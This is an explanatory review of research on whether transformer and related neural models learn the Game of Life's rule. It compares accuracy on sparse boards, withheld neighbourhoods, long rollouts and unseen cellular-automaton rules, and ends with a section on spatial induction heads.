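In one version of the network, training on the designed board succeeded more often than training on random boards for eight of ten training algorithms. With plain gradient descent with momentum, for example, the success rate rose from 60% to 95% of runs. But this network can only use the 3×3 neighbourhood, so once it has learned the rule, it works on boards of any density. A transformer also has to learn from the training boards to ignore cells outside that neighbourhood.

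### Ten training boards and a test with fewer contacts

Lopes and colleagues also tested a small transformer on sparse boards. They mainly studied STRAT, a modified transformer that splits each token's vector into one part that controls where attention goes and another that carries the information attention moves. They compared it with an ordinary transformer on several tasks, including Life on a 6×6 torus.

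Both models had one attention layer with four heads. STRAT had about 18,000 parameters and the ordinary transformer about 31,000. Lopes and colleagues trained them on only ten pairs of boards, but randomly shifted, rotated and reflected the pairs at each of 6,000 epochs. Life's rule treats all directions and positions alike, so each altered pair is still a correct example. The ordinary test used the remaining 757 pairs in the collection.

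For the harder test, Lopes and colleagues generated 500 new boards with fewer contacts (pairs of neighbouring live cells) than any training board. Each new board had exactly 7 live cells and 8 or 9 contacts, while the ten training boards had between 7 and 32 live cells and at least 10 contacts each. Every correct next board had at least one live cell, so a model that always predicted "dead" would score zero. The table gives board accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, with standard errors.

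| Model | Held-out boards | Boards with fewer contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80.5% ± 2.6 | 69.1% ± 12.9 |
| STRAT | 88.7% ± 2.7 | 79.3% ± 13.0 |

Average accuracy fell moderately, but individual runs differed widely. A standard error of 12.9 points over ten runs means a standard deviation of about 41 points between runs. With an average of 69%, some runs must have done very well and others very badly. On the held-out boards, the same runs had a standard deviation of only about 8 points, so models that performed similarly on ordinary boards had learned quite different things.

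The large spread also means the results can't support a ranking on the harder test, where STRAT's lead is 10.2 points with a standard error of 17.9. Its lead of 8.2 points on the held-out boards, with a standard error of 3.6, is better supported.

Failure in this test is weaker evidence against a local rule than LifeGPT's failure on sparse boards. Ten 6×6 boards contain only 360 neighbourhoods, and shifting them adds no new ones. Rotations and reflections add new arrangements, but not new neighbour counts. Some runs may therefore have learned a local rule that is wrong for some neighbourhoods. For example, a model that wrongly brought dead cells with no live neighbours to life would fail on only about 5% of half-full 6×6 boards, because few of them contain such a cell, but on nearly every board with seven live cells. A list of the cells that each run got wrong would show whether this happened.

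### Withholding neighbourhoods

A sharper test would withhold the correct next states of some neighbourhoods from training. A model that counts live neighbours would still predict those states correctly, while a look-up table would have no entry for those neighbourhoods.

Holding out whole boards is not enough to test whether a model has learned the rule. Shakhvalieva and colleagues held out 15% of the starting boards in a set of 200,000 Life histories on grids of up to 17×17 cells. Their best model predicted 66.1% of boards correctly on the ordinary test and an average of 65.8% on the tests outside the training distribution, which also included predictions further into the future. But the held-out boards would still have been made of neighbourhoods the model had seen in training. Similar scores on the two kinds of test also don't show that a model has learned the rule, since an ordinary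 transformer without repeated layers scored 8.2% and 7.5%.

Gray did withhold neighbourhoods, but on one-dimensional automata. In one experiment, a cell's next state depended on its own state and those of the two cells on each side, which gives 32 possible neighbourhoods. Gray hid the answers for eight of these by leaving cells with those neighbourhoods out of the training loss at every step. The hidden answers could still affect training indirectly, because the model predicted four steps in a row and a wrong state at a hidden cell could cause later errors in cells that were included in the loss.

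When the model passed its probabilities from one step to the next, all ten runs recovered the hidden answers, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When it rounded them to 0 or 1 first, only one run succeeded. When it predicted a single step, none did, and the average accuracy was 63.1%, barely above the 62.5% from always giving the most common hidden answer.

LifeGPT also learns from single steps, but Gray's last result doesn't imply that it would fail. In that automaton, the arrangement of the live cells matters as well as their number, so a model can't easily infer the outcomes for hidden neighbourhoods from the visible ones. In Life, it can if it counts the live cells. Single-step training on Life would therefore be a good test of whether a transformer tends to count or to store arrangements.

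Births would be the best cases to withhold from training. Researchers could hide half of the 56 arrangements of three live neighbours around a dead cell and leave the rest in. Of the nine neighbourhoods that differ from a birth by one cell, eight lead to a dead cell. A model that relied on similar-looking neighbourhoods would therefore predict "dead" for the hidden births, while a model that counted live neighbours would predict "live".

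To withhold the answers for several neighbourhoods from training, researchers would have to mask those answers, as Gray did, rather than discard every board containing one of the neighbourhoods. About one in seven random half-full 32×32 boards lacks a given neighbourhood, but only about one in nine million lacks all eight in a chosen set. No published experiment seems to have done this with a transformer trained on Life.

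### Shifted boards and new grid sizes

Researchers could check whether a trained model treats all positions alike by shifting one board to each of the 1,024 positions on a 32×32 torus, having the model predict the next board each time at temperature 0, and then shifting the predictions back. Any difference among the shifted-back predictions would show that the model doesn't treat all positions alike. This would take only about nine times as many predictions as the test on 110 boards.

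No such test of LifeGPT has appeared, and the shifts Lopes and colleagues used were part of the training, so they don't count as one. The closest substitute is Guo and Liu's finding that one of their transformers made nearly all its errors on border cells. The border of a torus is arbitrary, and shifting a board moves different cells onto it, so that model's answers must sometimes change when they shouldn't. Consistent answers across all shifts would be weaker evidence, because a model with a separate, correct table for each position would also give them.

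Grid size is the only change with direct results. The language models that Lo and colleagues fine-tuned were less accurate on boards larger than those in training. But these boards had dead cells beyond the edges instead of wrapping around as a torus, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results are weak evidence about a small transformer that predicts each cell directly.

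Board accuracy also falls partly because larger boards have more cells to get wrong. If the text model's accuracy per cell had stayed the same and its errors had been independent, its board accuracy would have fallen from 90.2% on 4×4 boards to about 79% on 6×6 boards. It fell to 70.9%, so the larger number of cells doesn't explain the whole loss, even within the range of training sizes. When Lo and colleagues trained on one size at a time and mapped the difference in errors between the text and picture models, they found it spread across the whole grid rather than concentrated in one region.

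The logic-gate circuit in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* ran on a larger grid, but it has the 3×3 neighbourhood built in, whereas a transformer has to find the neighbours again at each new width. To test whether a transformer has learned the rule, separately from whether it can find the neighbours, researchers could train it on several widths, supply each cell's row and column, and test it on a width not used in training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained on mixed sizes but report no results for grids larger than those in training. No one seems to have tested transformers trained on toroidal Life boards on a new board size.

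## Running the model for many steps

A model that has learned Life's rule can simulate the game for any number of steps by using each board it predicts as its next input. This is called a rollout, and it is exact only if the model predicts every cell of every board correctly.

### Why a rollout is a stricter test

The model computes each board from its previous output, so one wrong cell can cause more errors. The cell belongs to nine neighbourhoods, so it can affect up to nine cells one step later, and after 16 steps it can affect every cell of a 32×32 torus. On a random half-full board, one wrong cell changes about three cells of the next board on average, even if the model makes no further mistakes. Errors can also disappear. A wrong live cell in an empty region has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step without changing any other cell.

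After the first error, the model continues from its own incorrect board, which may never occur in the true history. This makes cell accuracy hard to interpret in a failed rollout. The model may apply the rule perfectly to the wrong board, but every difference from the true history still counts as an error. Accuracy can also be high when the predicted and true histories have become unrelated, because two unrelated boards with 5% of their cells live agree on about 90% of cells.

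Rollout accuracy avoids this problem because a rollout fails if even one cell is wrong. An exact rollout requires the model to predict each board in the true history correctly from the one before, which is harder than a one-step test because many more predictions have to be right. The model also has to work on boards that rarely arise at random, since Life usually leaves small clusters of live cells in mostly empty space after a number of steps.

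Lucas and colleagues found that rollouts of 30 steps were long enough to distinguish perfect models of Life from nearly perfect ones. How soon a model diverged depended on the start board and on which of the 512 neighbourhoods it got wrong. They also used learned models to plan moves in a game version of Life, where a player can flip one cell per step. With a model that had learned only 480 neighbourhoods, shorter plans worked better, because prediction errors accumulated over longer ones.

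### From cell accuracy to exact rollouts

Guo and Liu score rollouts of eight 8×8 boards, which contain 512 predicted cells. If a model gets each cell right with a probability of 99.9% and its errors are independent, the share of exact rollouts is

$$0.999^{512} \approx 0.60$$

so two in five rollouts fail. Longer simulations on larger boards demand far more. A run of 249 steps on a 32×32 torus contains 254,976 predicted cells, and for half of such runs to be exact, cell accuracy would have to be about 99.9997%.

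Real errors are not independent, as the clustered errors of Guo and Liu's retrained LifeGPT showed. Errors cluster partly because wrong cells cause more wrong cells, and partly because a model that misjudges one situation under a particular rule will tend to make several errors in the same rollout and none in many others.

Once a board has settled into still or blinking patterns, a model trained only on Life's rule receives the same few inputs repeatedly. At temperature 0, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so it gets each one right every time or wrong every time.

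### LifeGPT's simulations

Berkovich and Buehler put LifeGPT in a loop that they call an "autoregressive autoregressor". LifeGPT generates the next board one cell at a time, and the loop feeds the finished board back in as the new start board. They ran the final version at temperature 0 from their ten test boards for 249 steps, giving 250 states including the start. They didn't do the same at other temperatures because it would have taken too much time and computation.

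Seven runs were exact and three diverged. The table includes the number of live cells to expect after one step for the random boards.

| Start board | Result | What happens in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Exact | The board stays empty |
| Full | Exact | Every cell dies at the first step |
| Random, density 0.75 | Exact | About 27 cells are live after one step |
| Random, density 0.5 | Exact | About 280 cells are live after one step |
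| Random, density 0.25 | Diverged after one wrong cell | About 290 cells are live after one step |
| Blinkers | Exact | Two boards alternate |
| Cloverleaf | Exact | A known pattern develops on a mostly dead board |
| Hammerhead spaceship | Exact | A pattern travels across the board |
| Glider | Diverged after two wrong cells | A pattern travels diagonally |
| R pentomino | Diverged after one wrong cell | A small pattern grows for a long time |

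Several of the exact runs are easy. The boards that start empty or full are empty from the first step on. For the blinkers, the model only has to repeat two correct predictions. At a density of 0.75, overcrowding kills nearly all the live cells immediately. The half-full board is probably the hardest of the seven.

The R pentomino is much harder to predict than a blinker. According to MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, Conway worked out by hand that the other 11 five-cell patterns settle within 10 steps, but he could not determine the fate of this one without a computer. On an open plane, it has 116 live cells when it settles. LifeGPT predicted the first three steps correctly but got one cell wrong on the fourth, and the difference between the predicted and true boards then grew.

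The failures occurred mostly on sparse boards with live clusters near an edge, so Berkovich and Buehler suspect that the joined edges of the torus caused them. But long runs spend much of their time on sparse boards, so errors would often occur there even if sparse boards were no harder than others. The two random boards with about the same number of live cells after one step also had different outcomes, so chance may have decided some results.

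### What the three failures imply

The failures show that LifeGPT's predictions are not strictly local. If they were, the probability the model gives to each next state would depend only on the cell's 3×3 neighbourhood. At temperature 0, the model chose a wrong state in each of the three runs, so for some neighbourhood it must have given the correct state a probability of no more than one half. At temperature 1, it would then get that neighbourhood wrong at least half the time, wherever it occurred.

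The one-step test on 110 random boards used temperature 1. Even the rarest neighbourhoods, those with four or five live cells, should occur about

$$110 \times 1024 \times \frac{4!\,5!}{10!} \approx 89$$

times on these boards. A flaw in any one neighbourhood should therefore have produced at least about 45 wrong cells, spread over many boards. LifeGPT predicted 109 of the 110 boards perfectly. It must therefore have handled the same neighbourhood correctly on some boards and wrongly on others, so something outside the neighbourhood affected the result. That could be the cell's position, distant cells or the part of the next board already written.

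One possible reason lies in the training boards. A glider on an otherwise empty 32×32 board makes up 0.5% of the cells. About 100 of LifeGPT's 10,000 training boards had an expected density below 1%, but their live cells were scattered at random and seldom close together. By the formula for random boards, those 100 boards should contain only one or two births in total, whereas a glider needs two births at every step. During training, a nearly empty board was almost always followed by an empty one, so a model could learn to favour predicting "dead" on such boards with almost no extra training error.

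If LifeGPT has such a bias, it is weak, because the model simulated the spaceship for 249 steps without an error. Its errors are consistent with a model that almost always computes a cell's next state from the cell and its neighbors, but occasionally gets it wrong because of the rest of the board. Berkovich and Buehler propose training on boards whose parts have very different densities. This would be a good test of the explanation, because the training data would then include births in otherwise empty surroundings.

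### Settling each board before the next

LifeGPT always finishes one board before it starts the next. Guo and Liu tested how much this matters with a diffusion model, or denoiser, which starts with random noise in place of the future boards and turns it into a prediction over several passes through the network. The network was convolutional, so its architecture already encoded which cells are neighbours. It received eight Life boards on an 8×8 torus and had to produce the next eight.

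Guo and Liu trained one network and used it to generate eight boards in two ways, with eight passes each time. In joint generation, all eight boards can be revised until the end. In ordered generation, the network completes one board at a time, and each finished board stays fixed and serves as a clean input for the next. Joint generation completed 42.2% of rollouts and ordered generation 99.9%. Both methods used the same weights, so the network had learned Life's transition well enough to simulate it almost perfectly, but joint generation failed to make use of what it had learned.

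The next table shows the share of boards with no wrong cells at each step, for rollouts with more passes. Ordered generation stayed at 99.9% or above throughout.

| Predicted board | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, 4 layers | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 38.6% | 33.5% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Joint, 8 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 54.1% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 44.3% |

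Doubling the number of layers delayed the collapse by one board. Raising the number of passes from 8 to 49 hardly helped either, with joint generation staying between 42.2% and 43.2%. In principle, each pass could have made one more board correct by applying the rule to the board before it, but the network did not learn to do this. The rollouts that stayed correct probably include many boards that had already stopped changing, which the network could copy.

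Guo and Liu got a very different result when they trained the same design on simulated billiards, with three balls moving at constant velocity on a 16×16 torus. The network completed 99.2% of rollouts jointly and 100% in order. A ball at position *x* with velocity *v* will be at *x* + *kv* after *k* steps, wrapped around the torus, so the network can calculate its position directly from the observed frames without working out the positions in between.

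Life has no such general formula. To predict whether a cell is live after five steps, the network has to compute, explicitly or not, what happens around that cell in the first four. Knowing a later board isn't enough to confirm a guess about an earlier one, because different boards can have the same successor, as the empty and full boards do.

Guo and Liu also tried billiards in which balls that land on the same cell destroy each other. In 26 test runs, the first collision fell within the predicted frames. Three separately trained networks completed 73%, 92% and 81% of these runs when predicting the frames jointly, and each completed all 26 when predicting them in order. Even in billiards, order matters when later positions depend on an event the network has not yet predicted.

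The network can combine a few steps of the rule, so it doesn't need a separate pass for every Life board. In another version, after each pass it finalized every board it was at least 99% confident about, which completed 99.8% of rollouts in an average of 1.6 passes. However, when Guo and Liu showed it only every fourth board, so that each prediction had to cover four steps, even ordered generation failed on most boards that were still changing.

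Models trained to predict a board several steps ahead have the same difficulty. Bibin and Dereventsov trained minimal convolutional networks to predict Life after a fixed number of steps. Some learned to predict one or two steps, but none learned three or more under any of the settings tested. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained transformers to output only the final board. The best one, which applies the same layers repeatedly, got only about two thirds of boards right.

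That model does not seem to apply Life's rule once per round of processing. In one training run, it was right on 64.0% of boards both one step and ten steps beyond its training range, although nine more applications of the rule should have given it more chances to make mistakes. Its accuracy also peaked after three to five of the 24 rounds available. Many of the boards it had to predict at later steps may have already died out or begun to repeat, so the exact number of steps would matter less.

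### What an exact rollout proves

If a model predicts each board from the previous one alone, an exact rollout at temperature 0 proves that it is right on every board in the run. Once a board recurs, the run repeats, so further steps don't test the model on any new boards. A glider on an empty 32×32 torus returns to its starting place after 128 steps, so a run of 249 steps contains only 128 different boards, as would a run of a million steps.

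The start board also limits which cases the run can test. A glider never has more than five live cells, so no cell ever has six or more live neighbours. A model that wrongly kept a live cell alive when it had eight live neighbours could simulate gliders correctly for ever, but would make about two errors on a typical half-full 32×32 board. Even random start boards have few crowded neighbourhoods after the first steps, which also limits what we can conclude from the error-free games of the small transformer with 3×3 attention.

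An exact rollout also doesn't show how the model computes each step, since counting neighbors correctly and looking up correct table entries produce the same boards. A glider can reveal some differences in how the model treats different positions, because every four steps it regains its shape one cell further along the diagonal. If a strictly local model applies the same computation at every position and predicts four successive steps correctly, it will never fail on that glider. A model with a separate table for each position uses new entries as the glider moves, and it could fail there. But if those entries are also correct, no rollout of any length can distinguish the two models.

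## Predicting under rules the model has not seen

A model trained only on Life can store Life's 18-row rule table in its weights, and tests on Life boards can't show whether it could use any other table. If we changed one row so that a dead cell with six live neighbours also came to life, a model with a fixed Life table would get every such cell wrong, or about 56 cells on a random half-full 32×32 board. Under a rule chosen at random from the 262,144 possible tables, it would get only about half of all cells right.

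Several groups have trained transformers on many rules at once and tested them on rules left out of training, so the model has to get the rule from its input. Some researchers state the rule in the prompt, and the model only has to apply it. Others show the model a series of boards, and it has to infer the rule before applying it.

LifeGPT can't be given either test, because its prompt contains neither a rule nor a series of boards. Success on many rules therefore shows what a transformer can learn when its training requires it, not what LifeGPT learned from Life alone. But these tests are stricter than Life in one respect, since Life doesn't require a model to tell five live neighbours from six. A model that follows all 262,144 rules must distinguish all 18 situations, because any two of them have different outcomes under half of the rules.

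### Rules stated in the prompt

Berkovich and colleagues released AutomataGPT as a preprint in June 2025 and published it in *Advanced Science* in April 2026. Its prompt starts with the rule, written as a table of two rows and 18 columns. Each column stands for one situation and has a 1 in the row of the correct next state and a 0 in the other row. The 256 cells of a 16×16 start board follow these 36 digits, and the model writes the 256 cells of the next board. For each cell it has to find the neighbourhood, work out the situation and read the matching column.

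The researchers trained separate versions of the model on 2, 10 and 100 randomly chosen rules. The 100-rule version had 10,000 starting boards for each rule, or a million examples in all. The abstract calls these examples trajectories, but each covers a single step.

The test used 200 start boards under rules that were not in the training data. The 100-rule version predicted 197 of the next boards without a wrong cell, so its reported accuracy of 98.5% is the share of whole boards it got right. If cell errors were independent, the cell accuracy would be about 99.994%. With three failures in 200, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 4.3%. The test covered only one step. If the model failed independently at the same rate on every step, it would get through about 89% of eight-step rollouts without an error.

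The versions trained on 2 and 10 rules did much worse on the same boards. We would expect this, because a model trained on two rules can store both tables and use a single column of the prompt to tell which one applies. The 100-rule version could also have stored its tables, since 100 tables of 18 entries contain only 1,800 bits, but it would then have failed on new rules. Its success on them shows that it learned to read the table given in the prompt, although its training rules made up less than 0.04% of all possible rules.

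It is less clear how many rules a model needs for this. If the versions with fewer rules also had 10,000 boards per rule, then the 100-rule version trained on 10 to 50 times as many boards as they did, and the extra boards could explain part of the improvement.

### Recovering a rule from two boards

Berkovich and colleagues also trained versions of AutomataGPT on the reverse task, writing out the rule from a start board and its successor. The best version reached an "application accuracy" of 96% and an "exact rules-matrix match" of 82%. To measure application accuracy, a program applied the inferred rule to the start board and compared the result with the true next board, cell by cell.

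The scoring behind the second figure, 82%, gives full marks to any rule that turns the first board into the second, and gives other valid rules partial credit for each correct digit. The figure is therefore not the share of cases in which the model found the true rule. This scoring is reasonable because two boards seldom determine the whole table. For example, a random half-full 16×16 board contains a live cell with eight live neighbours less than half the time, and a board that is nearly empty or nearly full lacks most of the 18 situations. By a rough calculation, even an ideal solver would name all 18 entries correctly for fewer than one pair of boards in ten, because it would have to guess the missing ones.

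Berkovich and colleagues also checked whether the model did better on rules similar to those in its training set, as it would if it recalled a familiar rule and adjusted it. For the 100-rule version, the distance to the nearest training rules explained 10% of the variation in how well the inferred table matched the true one, and none of the variation in application accuracy. The check covers only partly correct answers, because they left out the perfect and invalid ones.

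In the published version, Berkovich and colleagues stress that they fixed the neighbourhood size in advance and considered only rules that depend on the neighbour count. The 18-column table builds in both assumptions, so AutomataGPT doesn't have to discover that a rule is local or that only the count matters. It still has to learn from examples which of the 512 neighbourhoods belong to each column.

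### Inferring a rule from several boards

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) is an early study of rule inference in one-dimensional automata. Each row had 20 cells, and a cell's next state depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. The model read ten successive rows and predicted the next one under rules that were not in its training data. It predicted 96% of cells correctly, which would make only about 44% of rows perfect if the errors were independent. Some errors were unavoidable because randomly generated rows don't always show the outcome for every five-cell neighbourhood.

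Accuracy fell to 80% when the model had to skip one row and predict the one after it, and below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Training the model to write out the rule as well raised accuracy on the longer skips to about 85%. When Burtsev gave the model the rule, it was nearly perfect when it skipped at most one row, but accuracy dropped to about 75% for longer skips. So the model struggled both to infer the rule and to apply it several times without writing down the rows in between.

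Guo and Liu set a stricter test on the 8×8 torus they used to compare position encodings. They trained on 131,072 of the 262,144 count-based rules, chosen at random, and held out the other half. As before, the model reads eight boards and must predict every cell of the next eight.

To solve this task, a model can work out the situation of the cell whose next state it has to predict, find an earlier cell in the same situation, and copy the state that cell had one board later. Copying works because the rule is the same everywhere. The method fails if the situation never occurred in the observed boards. A third of the sequences had this problem, so Guo and Liu removed them from the training data and the main test. In the remaining sequences, the observed boards always contain the information needed.

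The retrained LifeGPT design completed an average of 64% of rollouts under held-out rules. Its three training runs, which differed only in their random seed, completed 95%, 51% and 47%. Their cell accuracies, measured one step ahead from correct earlier boards, were 99.99%, 99.82% and 99.80%. The best run therefore completed about twice as many rollouts as the others, although its cell accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. The retrained AutomataGPT design completed about 16% of rollouts, which doesn't conflict with its 98.5% on single boards, because this test didn't state the rule.

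Guo and Liu also trained four sizes of an ordinary transformer with learned absolute positions. A model that did not use the observed boards to infer anything about the rule would complete about 4.1% of the rollouts under unseen rules.

| Transformer | Life only | Rules seen in training | Unseen rules | Unseen rules, each seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 100% | 28.7% | 25.8% | 17.8%, 28.6%, 31.2% |
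| 4 layers | 100% | 86.7% | 85.6% | 92.6%, 76.4%, 87.8% |
| 6 layers | 100% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 49.0%, 4.1%, 58.9% |
| 8 layers | 100% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 4.1%, 84.7%, 69.2% |

All four designs simulated Life perfectly when Life was the only rule, so perfect rollouts of one rule are weak evidence that a design can learn to infer others. The similar scores on seen and unseen rules suggest that the models didn't rely on stored rules, which would have helped only on the seen ones.

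Larger models weren't consistently better. Guo and Liu had wrongly predicted that accuracy would rise with size and that all of these models would stay near zero on unseen rules. Two runs, one with six layers and one with eight, never rose above the 4.1% floor. Runs that improved did so within the first 18,000 training steps, and Guo and Liu saw none rise above the floor later, even in runs of 200,000 steps.

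### Putting a situation and its outcome in one place

The likely obstacle is that a situation and its outcome are far apart in the sequence. A cell's next state comes 64 tokens after its current state, and its neighbours' current states are scattered around its own. The model has to combine these states before it can use the example.

Guo and Liu tested this by giving each token the 3×3 neighbourhood of its cell on the previous board, in addition to the cell's current state. Each token then contained a complete example of the rule, with the neighbourhood before the step and the state after it. The change added 704 parameters to the two-layer transformer and raised its accuracy on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%. The four-layer version's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 99.9%.

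This change gives the model both the cell's neighbours and the link between situation and outcome, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Guo and Liu separated the two effects with another attention model, in which a convolution always supplied the neighbours. When each stored item covered a single board, the model completed 87.9% of rollouts with learned positions and 15.6% without them. When each item covered two or three successive boards, it completed at least 99.8% with or without learned positions. Linking the boards therefore helps even when the model already has the neighbours.

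Supplying the previous neighbourhood made small models reliable, but a transformer can also learn the link without it. With 2D rotary positions and ordinary one-cell tokens, a four-layer transformer completed 99.3% of rollouts under unseen rules, compared with 82.6% for 1D rotary positions. With two layers, neither encoding got above 18%.

Of the models that had to learn to detect situations, the smallest perfect one had 2,625 parameters. Guo and Liu gave it a convolution to detect the situations and paired each situation with the state that followed it. This model is too small to have memorized its training rules. Recording which of the 262,144 rules were in the training half would take about 262,000 bits, and 2,625 parameters of 32 bits each hold only 84,000.

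These results also bear on whether a transformer stores individual neighbourhoods or groups them by neighbour count. Eight boards of 64 cells contain seven transitions, or 448 examples, so every context lacks at least 64 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods, and usually far more. Guo and Liu's filter guarantees that every situation the model needs has appeared, but not every arrangement. A model that only copied outcomes from identical arrangements would often have nothing to copy. The ordinary transformers that completed 99.9% of rollouts must therefore treat different arrangements with the same count alike. They could do this by counting live neighbours or by having learned which situation each arrangement belongs to.

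Errors in one of the less accurate models suggest that it looked up examples rather than first assembling a complete table. This model received neighbourhoods but had to link them to their outcomes itself. When a cell's situation had occurred only once among the observed transitions, the model got 7% to 23% of such cells wrong on the first predicted board, depending on the seed. When the situation had occurred at least 17 times, it got none of 119,722 cells wrong. One correct example is enough to fill in a table entry, but an attention head can easily miss that example among hundreds of similar ones.

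### When the needed situation never appears

Guo and Liu also tested cases where copying can't work. They used only rules under which live and dead cells have opposite outcomes, both with three live neighbours and with four. Life is not one of these rules, because a cell with three live neighbours will be live at the next step whatever its current state.

In each of the 768 test rollouts, the model had to predict the outcome for a combination of centre cell and neighbour count that never appeared in the observed boards. The correct answer was the opposite of the outcome for the same neighbour count with the other centre cell state, which did appear in the boards. The model therefore had to find that outcome and reverse it, and the reversal can only come from a regularity it learned across its training rules. Such cases are very rare, so Guo and Liu searched 3.86 million sequences to find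 the 768, and made similar cases 10% of each training batch.

A model that simulated everything else perfectly and guessed the missing outcome would complete about 58% of these rollouts. The two-layer transformer with previous neighbourhoods averaged 73.2%, but two of its three seeds scored 66.2% and 59.3%. It had mastered inferring rules from examples but had not reliably learned the regularity. The four-layer version averaged 97.2%. The ordinary transformer reached 78.6% with four layers and 5.3% with two.

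The model with 2,625 parameters, which was perfect on the main test, fell to 42.2%. It looks up the observed examples only once. A larger version with four successive lookups reached 99.5%, although its training also gave extra weight to the cells that required the reversal. A similar model went from 71.5% to 99.5% without that extra weight. More lookups might let a model detect that no example matches exactly and then use the related situation, but the larger versions also had more parameters, which could explain some of the gain.

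Gray's experiments with hidden neighbourhoods pose a related problem, but the hidden entries belong to the single rule the model is learning. The model has to infer them during training from their effects at later steps. Accuracy on the hidden entries stayed at its baseline until accuracy on the visible ones was high, then rose sharply. Gray found the same effect in a second task, chains of operations on integers, where training left out one pair of operators.

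### How a spatial induction head works

Guo and Liu measured what helps a transformer infer a rule, but did not establish which internal circuit infers it. In *Spatial Induction Heads* (October 2026), Kazemian, Xu and colleagues at Cornell University proposed such a circuit, proved that it could work and looked for it in trained models.

The idea comes from induction heads in language models. After the sequence A B C A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed the earlier A. One layer records which token came before each token, and the next layer uses that record to find the earlier A and copy what followed. This is simple in text because the relevant tokens are adjacent, but on a flattened grid a cell's next state depends on neighbours at several separate positions in the sequence.

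The first layer of a spatial induction head gathers those neighbours. A token needs two neighbourhoods from the previous board. One belongs to its own cell and shows which arrangement produced the state it now holds. Later tokens will use this as an example. The other belongs to the cell immediately to the right, whose state the token has to predict. For Life, these are two 3×3 blocks that overlap in six cells:

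```
O B B N
O B B N
O B B N
```

Here O marks a cell that only the token's own cell depends on, N marks a cell that only the next cell depends on, and B marks a cell that both depend on. Together, the two depend on 12 cells. With a five-cell neighbourhood, which leaves out the four diagonal neighbours, they depend on only eight.

Kazemian and colleagues describe two ways to gather these cells. The first uses a separate attention head for each cell, which puts each state in its own part of the token's vector. By their formula, a Life version would need 12 heads and vectors of 38 numbers, whatever the size of the board. The second uses one head for all the cells and a feed-forward network to identify which state came from which place. Both use learned position vectors to locate the cells.

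The second layer compares the neighbourhood of the cell it has to predict with the neighbourhoods stored at earlier tokens. Each cell that agrees adds to the score, so an exact match scores highest. The layer then takes a weighted average of the states held by those earlier tokens. Under a deterministic rule, every exact match has the same outcome, so the average gives the correct answer as long as the matches outweigh everything else. In a sequence of about 500 tokens with only one match, a score advantage of about 7.3 is provably enough.

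Suppose a dead cell has live neighbours above, to the left and to the right, and the model hasn't been given the rule. The first layer collects this arrangement. The second finds an earlier dead cell with live neighbours in the same three places and, because that cell came to life on the following board, predicts a live cell. This procedure uses the observed boards as a table with a separate entry for each arrangement, and copies the outcome without counting the live neighbours.

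### Accuracy on unseen rules

Kazemian and colleagues tested two-layer transformers on one- and two-dimensional automata. Their two-dimensional experiments use a five-cell neighbourhood, rather than Life's nine, on a 6×6 torus. The model reads eight boards and predicts the next four. They trained on about 316,000 rules and tested on about 10,900 others. Swapping live and dead throughout a rule gives an equivalent rule, so they kept both rules in the same set, either training or test. They also made sure that all 32 possible neighbourhoods appeared in the boards the model reads.

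| Automaton | Design | Cell accuracy in rollouts | Sequences with no wrong cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D, two states | One shared head | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| 1D, two states | One head per cell | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| 1D, three states | One shared head | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| 1D, three states | One head per cell | 100.00% | 99.89% |
| 2D, five-cell neighbourhood | One shared head | 100.00% | 100.00% |
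| 2D, five-cell neighbourhood | One head per cell | 99.99% | 99.89% |

For the last column, the model always received the correct earlier cells. The resulting accuracy equals rollout accuracy when the model always picks the most probable state, because a model that makes no mistakes given the correct earlier cells will generate those same cells in a rollout.

These scores are far above the 25.8% of Guo and Liu's ordinary two-layer transformer, although both models use learned positions and get no help linking situations to outcomes. The two-dimensional models in the table represent each token with 1,024 numbers instead of 64, trained on about 12 times as many sequences, counting repeats, and had to gather fewer neighbours. So two layers are enough to infer rules of this kind, and Guo and Liu's low score is probably due to the model's small width, its limited training or the larger neighbourhood.

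Kazemian and colleagues also trained models on random rules, under which a neighbourhood gives each next state with a certain probability. A circuit that averages over earlier matches should then predict the frequencies it has observed. If a neighbourhood has occurred *n* times and led to a live cell *m* times, the best estimate for a two-state automaton in this experiment is

$$\frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

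The trained models came very close to this, with an average divergence below 0.005 nats in every setting. This is stronger evidence for the matching stage than correct answers under deterministic rules, because fewer procedures would produce these probabilities.

### Probes and masking

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the proposed circuit, so Kazemian and colleagues also examined the model's layers. They trained linear probes at five points, from the initial embedding to the output of the second layer. One probe had to identify the whole neighbourhood of the cell the model was about to predict, and the other had to recover the probabilities given by the earlier matches. They tested each probe on rules it had not been trained on.

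The circuit implies where each probe should start to succeed. In a model with one head per cell, the neighbourhood should be readable straight after the first layer's attention. In a model with one shared head, it should become readable only after the feed-forward network has separated the states. The predicted probabilities should appear after the second layer's attention in both designs. The probes followed this pattern in all three settings. The result is more convincing because the neighbourhood became readable at different points in the two designs, as the theory predicted.

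They then masked attention in 20,000 test sequences. For each cell, they set the predicting token's first-layer attention weights on the relevant cells to zero and rescaled the other weights. In a separate test, they did the same to its second-layer weights on earlier tokens with a matching neighbourhood. As controls, they masked the same number of randomly chosen cells from the same board in the first layer, or of non-matching cells in the second. Accuracy fell when they masked the cells that should matter under the theory and hardly changed when they masked the control cells.

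The first-layer result shows that the token collects its neighbours directly, though it would be surprising if a two-layer model could do without them. The second-layer result is more informative because it shows that the trained models depended on the individual matches. If they had instead built up a summary of the rule while processing the boards and used that, hiding individual matches would have done little damage.

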